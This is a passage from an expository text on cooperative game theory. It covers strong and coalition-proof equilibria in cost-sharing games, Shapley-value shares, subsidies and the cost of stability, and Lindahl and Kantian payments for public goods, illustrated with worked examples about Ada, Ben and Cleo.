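Michel Goemans and Martin Skutella showed in 2004 that the core of such a game is non-empty exactly when building fractions of wells and pipes would not lower the total cost. Hoefer proves that a strong equilibrium also exists in that case. He extends this result to facilities that can serve only certain groups, such as wells that can supply only a limited number of people, provided that any part of a permitted group is also permitted.

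### Paying for the link that leaves one's own node

For some networks, a strong equilibrium always exists. Suppose everyone needs a connection to a town, and at least one participant lives at every other node of the network. The cheapest network is then a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the nodes without any loops. Each person can pay for the one link that leads from her node toward the town. If several people live at the same node, they can share the cost of that link.

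For example, suppose a road from Ada's farm to the town costs 5, a road from Ben's farm to Ada's costs 2, and a road from Cleo's farm to Ben's costs 3. Direct roads to the town would cost Ben 6 and Cleo 7. The cheapest network runs from Cleo to Ben to Ada to the town and costs 10. Ada pays 5, Ben 2, and Cleo 3. Ada pays as much as she would alone, even though the others also use her road.

Granot and Maschler (1998) prove in *Spanning network games* that these payments are in the core. Their proof can be adapted to show that the pledges are a strong equilibrium. Suppose a coalition finds a cheaper way to connect its members to the town while everyone else keeps paying for their own links. An outsider who follows these links from her node will eventually reach either the town or a member of the coalition, who is connected to the town. Everyone is therefore still connected, but the network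 now costs less than the original, which is impossible because the original was already the cheapest.

Epstein, Feldman and Mansour (2009), in *Strong equilibrium in cost sharing connection games*, show that a strong equilibrium also always exists when everyone wants to connect the same two points, and when people want to connect different points to a common source in a series-parallel network. Such a network is built by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. For networks with one-way links, Hoefer derives the second result from linear programming as well. This works because buying fractions of links in these networks saves nothing.

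### A link that creates a core but not a strong equilibrium

If some junctions in a network belong to nobody, there may be a core but no strong equilibrium. The core can also be empty. In an example from Granot and Maschler, three people want to connect to a common destination through a network with four such junctions. Connecting all three costs 140, and connecting any two costs 93. If no pair pays more than 93, all three together pay at most 139.5, which doesn't cover the 140.

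Hoefer moves the destination farther away, so that everyone also needs a new link that costs 20. Connecting all three people now costs 160, and connecting any two costs 113. If each person pays 160/3, or about 53.3, each pair pays about 106.7, which is less than 113. Nobody could do better alone either. Adding a third person to a pair raises the cost by 47, so connecting her separately must cost at least 67, including 20 for the new link. The equal payments are therefore in the core.

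But there is still no strong equilibrium. In any strong equilibrium, the three people would pay for a cheapest network, so they would pledge 140 in total to the old links. At least one pair would then be paying more than 93 for them. This pair could keep its pledges to the new link and spend only 93 on connecting to the old destination. The pair would save money and still be connected to the new destination, because the third person's pledge to the new link also stays in place.

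The core calculation assumes that a pair that left would have to pay the full 20 for the new link. As Granot and Maschler point out, adding the same cost to every coalition's bill can make an empty core non-empty. In this example, a new link costing only 1 would be enough, since each person could pay 47 and each pair's limit would be 94. But no price for the link would create a strong equilibrium, because a pair that changes its pledges can always leave the link's funding unchanged.

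The common-destination theorem guarantees that this game has pledges that pay for a cheapest network and that no individual would change alone. The game also has a nonempty core, but no set of pledges is stable against every coalition.

### Lamps with adjustable brightness

In another example, a triangular block has a street along each side. A lamp at a corner lights both streets that meet there, and each street needs a lamp at at least one end. Lamps at the corners cost 3, 5 and 7. Ada lives on the street between the corners that cost 3 and 7, Ben on the one between 3 and 5, and Cleo on the one between 5 and 7. This is a vertex cover game, in which the resources are the corners (vertices) of a network and each player needs at least one end of their own link.

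With ordinary lamps, the cheapest solution is to light the corners that cost 3 and 5, for a total of 8. Half a lamp at each corner would cost only 7.5, so the core is empty and there is no strong equilibrium.

Now suppose people can buy lamps of any brightness at a proportional price, and the brightness at each street's two corners must add up to at least one full lamp. The cheapest solution is half a lamp at each corner. Under the core conditions, Ada and Ben together pay at most 3, Ben and Cleo at most 5, and Ada and Cleo at most 7. Each person appears in two of these limits, so the payments can reach the required total of 7.5 only if every pair pays exactly its limit. The only payments in the core are therefore 2.5 for Ada, 0.5 for Ben and 4.5 for Cleo.

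However, nobody will pay for the lamp at the most expensive corner. Ben has no use for it. If Ada contributes to it, she can withdraw her money and get the same amount of light from the corner that costs 3, at 3/7 of the price. Cleo can do the same at the corner that costs 5, at 5/7 of the price. (The published proof has player 2 instead of player 3 here, apparently a misprint.) In a strong equilibrium, the players would have to pay for half a lamp at every corner, so no strong equilibrium exists.

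Making the lamps divisible creates a core, but it also makes it easier for individuals to replace one resource with another. Once the lamps are divisible, someone who withdraws a small pledge loses only a little light, which she can buy elsewhere, rather than the whole lamp.

The problem can also arise when people have to buy whole units. In Hoefer's version, each street needs four units of light in total and each corner can have any whole number of units. The cheapest solution is two units at each corner, and the only core payments are 10 for Ada, 2 for Ben and 18 for Cleo. Two units at the cheapest corner cost 6, so Ada must pay at least 4 of her 10 towards the most expensive corner. If she withdraws this money, that corner loses one unit, which she can replace for 3 at the cheapest corner. There is therefore no strong equilibrium, even though allowing fractions of units would not lower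 the total cost.

In other games, a strong equilibrium can exist even when a fractional solution would cost less than any whole one. Suppose pipes from several tanks meet at a junction, each pipe costs 1 to close, and each tank's owner wants to separate it from all the others. If all but one of the owners pay to close their own pipes, no coalition can improve on this. With ten tanks, this costs 9, while half-closing every pipe, as the linear program allows, would cost 5. The equivalence in the earlier covering games does not apply because each owner needs to block several routes, not just one.

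The result can also depend on how much each person needs. Hoefer proves that in the server backup game from the previous section, any core payments can be turned into a strong equilibrium if each owner needs a connection to only one other server. This may be impossible if each owner needs connections to at least three others.

### Repeated bills

In the pledge model, as Hoefer notes, the full cost c(S) is also the lowest cost that a coalition S can guarantee itself whatever outsiders do, since the worst they can do is pledge nothing. This connects the core with Aumann's original work on strong equilibrium. Aumann calls an outcome acceptable if, for every coalition, outsiders can prevent its members from all doing better. He reports a theorem that the acceptable outcomes of a game give the same payoffs as the strong equilibria of the game repeated infinitely many times, when players care about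 their average payoff.

For example, suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo pay for the adjustable lamps every year and can pledge only whole cents. If Ada moves her money to the cheapest corner, Ben and Cleo can respond by pledging nothing from then on. Ada would then have to pay 3 a year for light instead of 2.5. The core payments could therefore last, even though they are not stable in a single year. But carrying out this threat would leave Cleo's own street dark, and strong equilibrium does not require that she would want to carry it out.

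### Finding exact and approximate equilibria

The linear programs also help determine how hard it is to find a strong equilibrium. In vertex cover games, a fast algorithm can find one or show that none exists. If all lamps cost the same, a strong equilibrium exists exactly when the smallest number of lamps needed to light every street equals the largest number of streets of which no two share a corner. A square block has a strong equilibrium because two lamps light all four streets and two opposite streets share no corner. A triangular block has none because it needs two lamps but any two of its streets share a corner.

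Hoefer also gives a fast method for edge cover games, where each person is a node in a network and needs at least one link touching it. In facility location games, a fast algorithm can check whether a given set of pledges is a strong equilibrium, but deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. In games where people connect to a common source through one-way links, deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as any NP-complete problem.

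If no strong equilibrium exists, people may still be able to agree on pledges that are approximately stable. For lamps, Hoefer describes an algorithm that goes through the streets one at a time. If a street is still dark, its resident raises equal offers to both corners until one is fully funded. For the triangular block with ordinary lamps, suppose Ben goes first. He offers 3 to each of his corners, which pays for the cheaper one. Ada's street is now lit, so she pays nothing. Cleo then pays the missing 2 for the lamp that costs 5.

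Ben pays 6 in total but could pay only 3 by withdrawing one of his pledges. The algorithm guarantees that no coalition can reduce every member's payment by more than half. Each person's offer to a single corner acts as her γ_i in the earlier proof, so no coalition can pay less than the sum of its members' offers. Since each person pledges that amount to at most two corners, the coalition's current payment is at most twice that sum. The bought lamps also cost at most twice as much as the cheapest solution.

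For general covering games, the factor of 2 becomes the largest number of sets that can serve any one person. For facility location, the factor is 3 if connection costs behave like distances, meaning that a detour never costs less than a direct route.

Another option is to collect less than the full cost from the participants, though someone else would then have to pay the rest. Suppose three travellers need hotel rooms, each room costs 1, and any two of them can share one. They need two rooms, at a cost of 2. If no pair pays more than the 1 it would pay for a room on its own, all three together can pay at most 1.5, or three quarters of the bill. *Approximate Core Allocations for Edge Cover Games* (2023) proves that participants in an edge cover game can always cover at least this fraction of the cost without giving any coalition a reason to leave.

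### Deviating groups that may fall apart

An arrangement is not a strong equilibrium if a coalition has a plan that would benefit its members, even if they would not follow it. Moreno and Wooders (1996) consider this requirement too strong, because the coalition's deviation may itself be vulnerable to further deviations.

The adjustable lamps illustrate the objection. Suppose Ada pays 3 for a full lamp at the cheapest corner, Cleo pays 5 for one at the next corner, and Ben pays nothing. Nobody can gain by changing only their own pledge. However, Ada and Cleo could instead buy half a lamp at each corner for 7.5 and share the saving of 0.5, so the arrangement is not a strong equilibrium. But under that agreement, whichever of them was paying for the most expensive corner would want to move her money to a cheaper one, so neither has much reason to trust it.

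Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, study situations like this, where people can discuss their plans freely but cannot make binding commitments. They argue that any meaningful agreement must be self-enforcing, including an agreement to deviate. A coalition-proof equilibrium therefore only has to withstand self-enforcing deviations that benefit every member of the coalition. A deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group within the coalition can gain by a further self-enforcing deviation. A single person's deviation is self-enforcing if it is her best option.

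The definition is applied first to individuals and then to larger groups. In the lamp example, Ada and Cleo's plan fails because one of them would deviate again. Any other plan that saved them both money would also have to use the most expensive corner and would fail for the same reason. Ben already pays nothing, so no coalition that includes him can make all its members better off. The original arrangement is therefore coalition-proof, even though it costs 8 and the cheapest solution costs 7.5. Coalition-proof equilibria, unlike strong equilibria, do not always minimise the total cost.

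The licences that cost 7 for all three people give a different result. If Ada and Ben switch to a two-person licence and pay 2 each, neither wants to deviate again alone, because the licence would lapse and a replacement would cost at least 4. Their deviation is self-enforcing, so paying 7/3 each is not coalition-proof. Cleo, who has lost her licence, might then offer to share one with Ben and pay more than half the cost. Her offer does not make the original arrangement coalition-proof, because the definition considers only further deviations within the group that has already deviated, which does not include Cleo.

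## Cost shares set by a formula, and subsidies that keep an assignment in place

Ada, Ben and Cleo each need a water supply. A private well would cost Ada 1, Ben 1/2 and Cleo 1/3, or about 1.83 in total. A shared pipe would cost 1.1 no matter how many of them use it. The water company divides the pipe's cost equally among its users, so each person chooses only between the pipe and a well.

Ada, Ben and Cleo can share a pipe that costs 1.1, split equally among its users, or use their own wells, which cost 1, 0.5 and 0.33 respectively. If all three use the pipe, each pays about 0.37, so Cleo leaves for her well. Ada and Ben then pay 0.55 each, so Ben leaves for his. Ada would now pay the full 1.1 for the pipe, so she digs her own well. They spend 1.83 in all instead of 1.1, and nobody wants to go back, because the first to return would have to pay for the whole pipe. The example comes from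 *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues.

As in any Nash equilibrium, a person who leaves expects the others to keep their choices. But here people choose resources, not payments, and the rule raises the others' payments when she leaves. Cleo saves 0.03 by leaving and adds 0.37 to what Ada and Ben pay.

The loss is due to the formula, since the three would keep the pipe if they could pledge money freely. Pledges of 0.6 by Ada, 0.3 by Ben and 0.2 by Cleo cover its cost, and each is less than the price of that person's well, so nobody would withdraw. These payments are also in the core, because no pair would save money by leaving. Ben and Cleo together pay 0.5 and would need 0.83 for two wells, while any pair that includes Ada pays at most 0.9 and would need 1.1.

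While the formula applies, no group can return to the pipe without at least one member paying more. If all three returned, Cleo would pay 0.37 instead of 0.33. If only Ada and Ben returned, Ben would pay 0.55 instead of 0.5. The three wells are therefore a strong equilibrium, although they cost 0.73 more than the pipe. With free pledges, by contrast, every strong equilibrium has the lowest possible total cost.

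### Why a stable outcome always exists

Equal splitting guarantees that some choice of resources is unilaterally stable, which free pledges do not. The proof uses a potential function, a number that falls whenever anyone makes a change that lowers her own bill. Anshelevich and colleagues take this method from Robert Rosenthal and from Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley.

The potential of an assignment is the sum of cH_x over all resources in use, where c is the resource's cost, x is the number of people using it, and H_x = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/x. When one of the x users leaves a resource, the potential falls by c/x, the share she was paying, and when she joins another, it rises by her new share. So when she switches, the potential changes by the same amount as her own bill, however other people's bills change.

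| Who uses the pipe | Total cost | Potential | Last person to leave, and her or his saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.100 | 2.017 | |
| Ada and Ben | 1.433 | 1.983 | Cleo, 0.033 |
| Ada | 1.933 | 1.933 | Ben, 0.050 |
| Nobody | 1.833 | 1.833 | Ada, 0.100 |

There are only finitely many ways to choose resources, and the potential never returns to an earlier value, so people who keep making improvements must eventually reach a stable outcome and stop. The number of moves this takes can grow exponentially with the number of people.

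In the earlier square, whose sides each cost 1, Ada and Ben want to connect different pairs of opposite corners, and no pledges are stable if they can choose them freely. Their routes share exactly one side whichever way they go, so if they split the cost of that side equally, each always pays 1.5. Neither gains by switching routes, and the payments are in the core.

The proof depends on equal shares. The payments of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 are in the ratio 6:3:2, so a rule that charged users in proportion to those weights could keep everyone on the pipe. But weights can also leave some games with no stable outcome, as Chen and Roughgarden (2006) show in *Network Design with Weighted Players* with the following example.

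Three people have weights of 4, 2 and 1 and need to reach the same destination. The two heavier people each have a private route and a route that ends in a common final link. The lightest person has no private route, but she can take either of the others' routes to the final link.

1. When the lightest travels with the heaviest, the middle person is left alone on the other route and switches to her private one.
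2. The heaviest now has to pay more for the final link and switches to a private route too.
3. The lightest moves to the middle person's former route, and the middle person comes back to share it.
4. With more people on the final link, the heaviest returns, and the lightest goes back to travelling with the heaviest.

Two people with different weights always have a stable outcome. For three or more people, Chen and Roughgarden prove only that some outcome is approximately stable, and the guarantee weakens with the logarithm of the largest weight.

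### How much the best stable outcome can cost

The potential also gives an upper bound of H_n on the price of stability, which is the cost of the cheapest stable outcome divided by the lowest possible cost. With n people, each resource in use adds at least its cost and at most H_n times its cost to the potential. If everyone starts at the cheapest solution, which costs C, the potential is at most H_nC. Every improving move lowers the potential, so the stable outcome they reach costs at most H_nC.

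The limit is about 1.83 for three people and about 5.2 for 100. No smaller limit holds in general. In the water example the ratio is 1.83/1.1, or about 1.67, and it approaches 1.83 as the price of the pipe falls towards 1. The same limit applies if a resource's cost rises with the number of users, as long as each new user adds no more to the cost than the previous one did.

In networks where people can use links in both directions, the worst case may be milder. In *Enforcing efficient equilibria in network design games via subsidies* (2011), the worst example known to Augustine, Caragiannis and colleagues has a ratio of about 2.2.

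These results concern the best stable outcome. The worst stable outcome can cost n times the minimum. This happens in the earlier example with free pledges, where n people share a link that costs n although another link costs 1.

### Shares that fall when others join

An equal share of one resource's cost is an example of the Shapley value, which charges each person the amount she adds to the total cost when she joins, averaged over all possible orders of joining. If the pipe is the only source of water, whoever joins first adds 1.1 and the others add nothing. Each of the three people comes first in a third of the orders, so each pays about 0.37.

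Kesselheim proves that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the cost, people with the same effect on every group's cost must pay the same, anyone who never adds to a group's cost must pay nothing, and dividing two costs separately and adding each person's shares must give the same result as dividing the combined cost.

Including the wells changes the calculation. Ada then adds 1 if she comes first, 0.6 if she comes just after Ben, 0.77 if she comes just after Cleo, and 0.27 if she comes last, for an average of 0.65. The next table shows the same calculation for every group that might want water.

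| Who wants water | Lowest cost | Ada pays | Ben pays | Cleo pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1.00 | 1.00 | | |
| Ben | 0.50 | | 0.50 | |
| Cleo | 0.33 | | | 0.33 |
| Ada and Ben | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 | |
| Ada and Cleo | 1.10 | 0.88 | | 0.22 |
| Ben and Cleo | 0.83 | | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| All three | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

These shares are cross-monotonic, meaning that nobody's share rises when another person joins. Cross-monotonic shares are in the core if they exactly cover the lowest cost c(S) of serving each coalition S. The members of S would pay c(S) in total if they were the only ones served. None of them pays more when everyone else joins, so together they still pay at most c(S).

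Equal shares of the pipe's cost also fall as more people use it, but the argument does not apply to equal splitting. If Cleo were the only user, that rule would charge her 1.1, although she can get water for 0.33. The water company would have to know what every well costs to use the shares in the table.

A game can have a core without having cross-monotonic shares that cover the cost. In the previous section, software licences cost 4 for two people and 7 for three. If a fourth person, Dan, joins, two licences for two people cover everyone for 8, and payments of 2 each are in the core. But without Dan, the other three have an empty core. Any rule that collects 7 from them makes some pair pay more than the 4 they would pay without the third person.

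Cross-monotonic shares are useful when an organiser does not know how much people value a service. She can quote everyone a share, drop those who refuse, recalculate and repeat until everyone left accepts. Since shares never fall as people drop out, nobody who refused will later regret it. According to *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* (Zou, Uetz and colleagues, 2023), cross-monotonic shares also protect the organiser against groups that coordinate false answers. In some network problems, the known rules of this kind are only guaranteed to collect half the cost, and someone else has to pay any shortfall.

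### The cost of stability

An outside subsidy can also make up for an empty core. If the three hospitals each pay $3 million for their shared X-ray machine, none gains by leaving alone, so a city that only wants to prevent single departures doesn't need to pay anything. To keep pairs from leaving to buy the $5 million machine, the city has to reduce each hospital's payment to $2.5 million, which requires a total subsidy of $1.5 million.

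Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2018), in *Bounds on the Cost of Stabilizing a Cooperative Game*, from whom the example comes, call this amount the cost of stability. It is the smallest outside payment that gives a game a core, if the payer provides it only when everyone stays together. For a cost game it equals

c(N) − the largest total payment for which every coalition S pays at most c(S).

Zou and colleagues define the almost core as all payments that satisfy the core conditions for every coalition smaller than the whole group. The payments need not add up to c(N). If the largest total in the almost core is less than c(N), the difference is the cost of stability. If it is more, the difference is the largest tax that an authority could impose on the whole group without giving any smaller coalition a reason to leave. In the water example, Ada, Ben and Cleo could pay 0.6, 0.5 and 0.33. This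 is the largest total in the almost core, and it is 0.33 more than the pipe costs.

Finding the largest total in the almost core can be harder than finding a payment in the core. In networks where a participant lives at every node except the town, core payments are easy to find, because each person can pay for her own link towards the town. But Zou and colleagues prove that finding the largest almost-core total in these games is NP-hard. They also give a fast method that always reaches at least half of the largest total.

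Bachrach and colleagues calculate how large the cost of stability can be in different types of games. The table gives their limits, except the one for delivery rounds.

| Type of game | Largest possible subsidy | With 100 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Costs never fall when people join, and groups never lose by merging | 1 − 1/(ln n + 1) of the cost | 82% |
| The same, and the cost depends only on the number of people | (n − 2)/(2n − 2) of the cost | 49% |
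| Shared delivery rounds | 1/3 of the cost | 33% |
| Gains to be divided, and groups never lose by merging | √n − 1 times the gain | 900% |
| The same, and the gain depends only on the number of people | (n − 1)/(n + 1) times the gain | 98% |

The limit for delivery rounds is a result of Alejandro Toriello and Nelson Uhan, for distances that are the same in both directions. Besson Niebles, Bouveret and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Stability of Subadditive Games and Traveling Salesman Games*, apply it to farmers who share a vehicle that collects their produce and takes it to a customer. Some of the farmers thought they would do better on their own, and others thought that certain members cost the association too much. Besson Niebles and colleagues therefore consider only departures by one person or by everyone except one person. If some subsidy is necessary to prevent these, and merging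 never costs groups more, the smallest sufficient subsidy is

c(N) − (the sum, over all participants j, of the cost of serving everyone except j)/(n − 1).

For the hospitals this is 9 − 15/2, or 1.5. It equals the full cost of stability because, with three hospitals, only single hospitals and pairs could leave. In larger games it can be much less than the full cost. If the six friends who need two four-person boats each pay 1/3, no single person and no group of five gains by leaving, so preventing only those departures requires no subsidy. But groups of four do gain, and the full cost of stability is 0.5.

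### Subsidies under equal splitting

The opposite can happen when a formula sets the shares. In the water example the core is not empty, so the cost of stability is zero. But to keep Cleo on the pipe, the company would need a subsidy of 0.1, which would lower each equal share to 0.33.

Augustine and colleagues study this problem for networks in which one person lives at every node except the town. Suppose a ring road links the town and three farms, and each of its four sections costs 1. Any three sections connect everyone. If the planner leaves out one of the two sections that end at the town, the farms lie along a single road. The person at the far end uses the first section alone, shares the second with one neighbour and the third with both. She pays 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, but she could build the missing section for 1.

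The cheapest way to keep her on the planned road is to subsidise the section that only she uses, because none of that money reduces anyone else's bill. A subsidy of 0.83, or 28% of the cost of the road, is enough. No subsidy is needed in the core, where each person can pay 1 for the section that leads from her farm towards the town.

With more farms the percentage rises towards 1/e, or about 37%. If n people live along the road and the planner pays for the k sections farthest from the town, the last person's bill is 1/(k + 1) + ... + 1/n. For large n this is close to ln(n/k), which equals 1 when k = n/e. Augustine and colleagues prove that 37% is enough to stabilise any cheapest network of this kind. If the planner must pay for each link in full or not at all, some networks need 61%.

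These figures are for a network the planner has already chosen. In the ring with three farms, leaving out a section between two farms costs no more and needs no subsidy. But Augustine and colleagues prove that deciding whether some cheapest network is stable without a subsidy is NP-hard.

The next table compares the two kinds of subsidy. Neither limits the other, because the first depends on the formula and the second depends on what groups could do on their own.

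| Arrangement and total cost | Equal splitting, against one person at a time | Freely chosen shares, against every group |
|---|---|---|
| Three people share the pipe (1.1) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Three farms along one road (3) | 0.83 | 0 |
| Three hospitals share a machine (9) | 0 | 1.5 |
| Six friends in two boats, four in one and two in the other (2) | 0 | 0.5 |

### Payments that a person loses by leaving

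The water company wastes most of its subsidy of 0.1, because Ada and Ben would stay without it. It could instead pay Cleo 0.033 if she stays on the pipe. Ben would be willing to pay her this himself, since his bill would rise from 0.37 to 0.5 if she left.

Anshelevich and Zhu (2020), in *Forming better stable solutions in Group Formation Games*, examine such payments in a model of internet exchange points, where networks meet to pass traffic to each other. Each participant pays to join a facility and loses money for every partner who is not there. Suppose Ada can join for nothing and Ben for 1.1, and each loses 1 unless both join. The total cost is lowest, at 1.1, when both join, but Ben would rather stay out and lose 1, so the only stable outcomes cost 2 in total. A payment of 0.1 that Ben forfeits by leaving is enough to keep him, and Ada has reason to make it because she would lose 1 without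 him.

Anshelevich and Zhu prove that payments between participants at the same facility can always stabilise the cheapest outcome, and that nobody has to pay a partner more than she would lose if that partner left. If a central coordinator makes the payments, the total needed is at most

1 − (2/5 × the price of stability)

of the lowest possible cost. The price of stability is at most 2 in this model, so when the best stable outcome costs twice the minimum, a fifth of the minimum is enough to stabilise the cheapest outcome. When good stable outcomes exist, the guarantee is weaker, but the coordinator also has less to gain from paying. The result assumes that anyone who moves expects to pay nothing towards the running of her new facility. Since this makes leaving look as attractive as possible, the outcome remains stable if people are less optimistic.

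An authority that can charge people who leave may not need to spend anything. Each hospital in the X-ray example would stay if it had to pay $0.5 million to leave, because a pair that left would spend $5 million plus $1 million in fees, as much as it pays now. Besson Niebles and colleagues prove, as do Zou and colleagues, that in any cost game with an empty core, the smallest sufficient fee per person is the cost of stability divided by the number of participants. Nobody pays the fee if everyone stays, but the authority must be able to collect it from people who have left.

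A promise can also be free if it depends on what other people do. Bachrach and colleagues describe such a scheme by Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz. Suppose n people share the link that costs n, and an outsider promises to refund anyone who uses the cheap link while somebody else is still on the expensive one. Switching now lowers each person's bill, whatever the others do. Once they have all switched, the outsider owes nothing. The promise works only if people believe she could pay. Such a promise cannot replace the subsidy for the hospitals, because the city owes that money when all three stay.

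## Public goods: voluntary contributions, personal prices and the core

A public good is something everyone can enjoy once it exists, whoever paid for it, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for the others. Nobody can stop Cleo from enjoying an open park beside her house, for example, whereas a water company can cut off someone who doesn't pay.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo are planning such a park. Each unit of land costs 1, and a park of size G is worth 6√G to Ada, 4√G to Ben and 2√G to Cleo, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Together they value the park at 12√G and do best with a size of 36, which is worth 72 and costs 36, for a gain of 36. The same calculation gives a maximum gain of 25 for Ada and Ben, 16 for Ada and Cleo, 9 for Ben and Cleo, and 9, 4 and 1 for Ada, Ben and Cleo alone.

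### Voluntary contributions

Write v_i(G) for the value of the park to participant i and g_i for her contribution, so that her payoff is v_i(G) − g_i. If the others' contributions stay fixed, each unit of money she adds enlarges the park by one unit. Her payoff changes by v_i′(G) − 1, where v_i′(G) is what the next unit of land is worth to her. In a voluntary contribution equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium, nobody wants to give more or less, so

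- v_i′(G) = 1 for everyone who contributes;
- v_i′(G) ≤ 1 for everyone who gives nothing.

The next unit is worth 3/√G to Ada, and this value falls to 1 when the park reaches size 9. Ben would stop at 4 and Cleo at 1. Ada therefore buys 9 units, and the other two pay nothing.

For the three together, the next unit is worth the sum of what it is worth to each. Their total payoff is largest when

v_1′(G) + v_2′(G) + ... + v_n′(G) = 1,

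a condition usually named after the economist Paul Samuelson. In a voluntary contribution equilibrium, a single contributor's term already equals 1. If anyone else would benefit from a larger park, the sum exceeds 1 and the park is too small. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Funding Public Projects*, describe this under-provision as the main conclusion of the classic literature on private contributions.

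A larger population widens the gap. Ten people like Ada would still buy only 9 units in total, although 900 would be best for them.

### Personal prices

Ada stops at 9 because she pays the full cost of each extra unit. In a Lindahl equilibrium, each person instead pays her own price per unit. The personal prices add up to the cost of a unit, and at these prices everyone wants the same amount. Erik Lindahl introduced the idea in 1919, and Duncan Foley gave it its modern form in 1970.

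Under the reaction assumption, each person takes her price as given and chooses the size of the park as if she alone decided it. She wants more land until v_i′(G) equals her price p_i. Since the prices add up to 1, Samuelson's condition holds and the park has its best size. At a size of 36, the next unit is worth 1/2 to Ada, 1/3 to Ben and 1/6 to Cleo, so these are their prices.

| | Voluntary payment | Payoff | Lindahl price | Lindahl payment | Payoff |
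|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 9 | 9 | 1/2 | 18 | 18 |
| Ben | 0 | 12 | 1/3 | 12 | 12 |
| Cleo | 0 | 6 | 1/6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 9 | 27 | 1 | 36 | 36 |

Ada behaves as if Ben and Cleo would add 1 for every unit she adds, so r = 1 in the earlier notation. If she instead expected their 18 to stay fixed, she would withdraw her whole payment, because 18 already buys more land than she would buy on her own.

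Moving from voluntary contributions to Lindahl prices does not necessarily benefit everyone. In this example, Ada gets the entire improvement. Without Cleo, Ben would lose from the change, getting 10 at Lindahl prices instead of the 12 he would get by letting Ada buy her 9 units. The definition of the core excludes that option and sets Ben's payoff on his own at 4, which is what he could get from a park he paid for himself.

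### Why Lindahl payments are in the core

Foley proved that a Lindahl equilibrium is always in the core. With payoffs in money and a constant cost of 1 per unit, the proof has four steps.

1. Take any coalition S and let z be the size of park that would give its members the largest total gain if they paid for all of it. Then v(S) is the sum of v_i(z) over the members, minus z.
2. Each member could have chosen z at her personal price. Since she preferred G, her payoff is at least v_i(z) − p_i z.
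3. Add these inequalities for all the members. Because no price is negative and everyone's prices add up to 1, the members' prices add up to at most 1. Their payoffs therefore sum to at least v(S), and S cannot block.
4. For everyone together, the payments exactly cover the cost. The payoffs therefore sum to no more than v(N), and by the third step they sum to no less.

In the similar proof for private goods, the payments cancel because the members of a coalition trade only with each other. With a public good, a coalition acting alone loses the outsiders' money. Ada and Ben would choose 25 units of land on their own and pay 25 for them, but at their Lindahl prices those units would cost them only about 20.8.

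This loss also keeps the core large. In a market for private goods, the core shrinks towards the competitive equilibria as the number of traders grows. Now suppose that k copies of Ada, Ben and Cleo plan a park together. Each Ada has a Lindahl payoff of 18k, but the core allows any one of them a payoff from 9 to 36k − 9. With ten copies, the Lindahl payoff is 180 and the range is 9 to 351. A small group has little power to object to its payments because it would lose what everyone else pays by leaving.

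### Scaling all payments alike

The economist John Roemer proposed a condition that leads to the same payments without prices. Each person considers multiplying everyone's payments, including her own, by the same number t. The payments are a Kantian equilibrium if each person's preferred t is 1.

For participant i, the payoff would be v_i(tG) − t g_i. At t = 1, a small increase in t changes it at the rate G v_i′(G) − g_i, which must be zero. Therefore g_i = v_i′(G)G, which is exactly what she would pay at a Lindahl price of v_i′(G). For the park, the payments are again 18, 12 and 6. (It is also a Kantian equilibrium for nobody to pay, because any multiple of zero is zero.)

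The Kantian and Lindahl conditions coincide when cost is proportional to size. Suppose instead that a path of length G costs G²/2, and each unit of length is worth 3 to Ada and 1 to Ben. The best length is 4, which costs 8. In the Kantian equilibrium, Ada pays 6 and Ben pays 2. At Lindahl prices of 3 and 1 per unit, they would pay 12 and 4, twice the cost, and somebody would have to receive the surplus of 8.

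Under the Kantian payments, each person pays a fixed share of the total cost, as in the related concept of ratio equilibrium. Kroer and Peters (2026) explain in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* that several such concepts coincide if doubling the amount of a public good doubles its cost. The core proof also works for ratio equilibrium, with cost shares in place of prices.

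### Why nobody would reveal her value

To set Lindahl prices, an organiser has to know how much each person values an extra unit of the good. If he asks, a person who understates her value lowers her own price.

Suppose Ben and Cleo answer honestly, but Ada claims that the park is worth only 3√G to her, half its true value. The organiser now chooses a size of 20.25 and charges her 6.75. Her payoff rises from 18 to 20.25, while Ben's falls from 12 to 9 and Cleo's from 6 to 4.5.

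If all three know each other's values and choose their answers strategically, then in the only Nash equilibrium Ada claims a value of about 5.3√G, Ben claims about 1.3√G and Cleo claims zero. The park is then about 11 units, only slightly larger than the 9 units Ada would buy voluntarily.

The same problem arises in *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025), where several research groups might want data from the same telescope. Charging users in proportion to the values they report covers the cost exactly but rewards them for understating those values. Payment rules that make honest reporting each user's best choice remove this incentive but lose some of the gains. The paper uses such rules repeatedly, with budgets of artificial credits, and allows the organiser to exclude users. The result is close to the core, but the guarantee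 weakens as the number of users, n, grows, in line with the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n.

### Projects with refunds

An organiser can ask people for pledges instead of asking how much they value a project. For a single all-or-nothing project, like the earlier one that costs 12, everyone makes a pledge. The organiser builds the project if the pledges cover the cost and returns the money if they don't. In 1989, Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman showed that this kind of game can produce exactly the core.

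In that example, every Nash equilibrium in which the project goes ahead gives core payments, but there are also equilibria in which it fails.

To exclude these failures, Bagnoli and Lipman use a refinement of trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. The basic concept requires each person's choice to remain optimal when there is a small chance that others choose something else by mistake. Suppose that nobody would pledge more than her value, even by mistake. If Ada pledges nothing, the project cannot go ahead, because Ben and Cleo together value it at only 10. If she pledges 3, it goes ahead whenever the other two pledge a total of at least 9, and she gains 7, because it is worth 10 to her. Otherwise, she gets her money back. Pledging nothing is therefore not optimal for her.

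If a public good comes in several units, as street lamps do, people pledge towards one unit at a time and stop at the first unit they fail to fund. Bagnoli and Lipman assume that everyone always prefers more units but values each extra unit less than the last.

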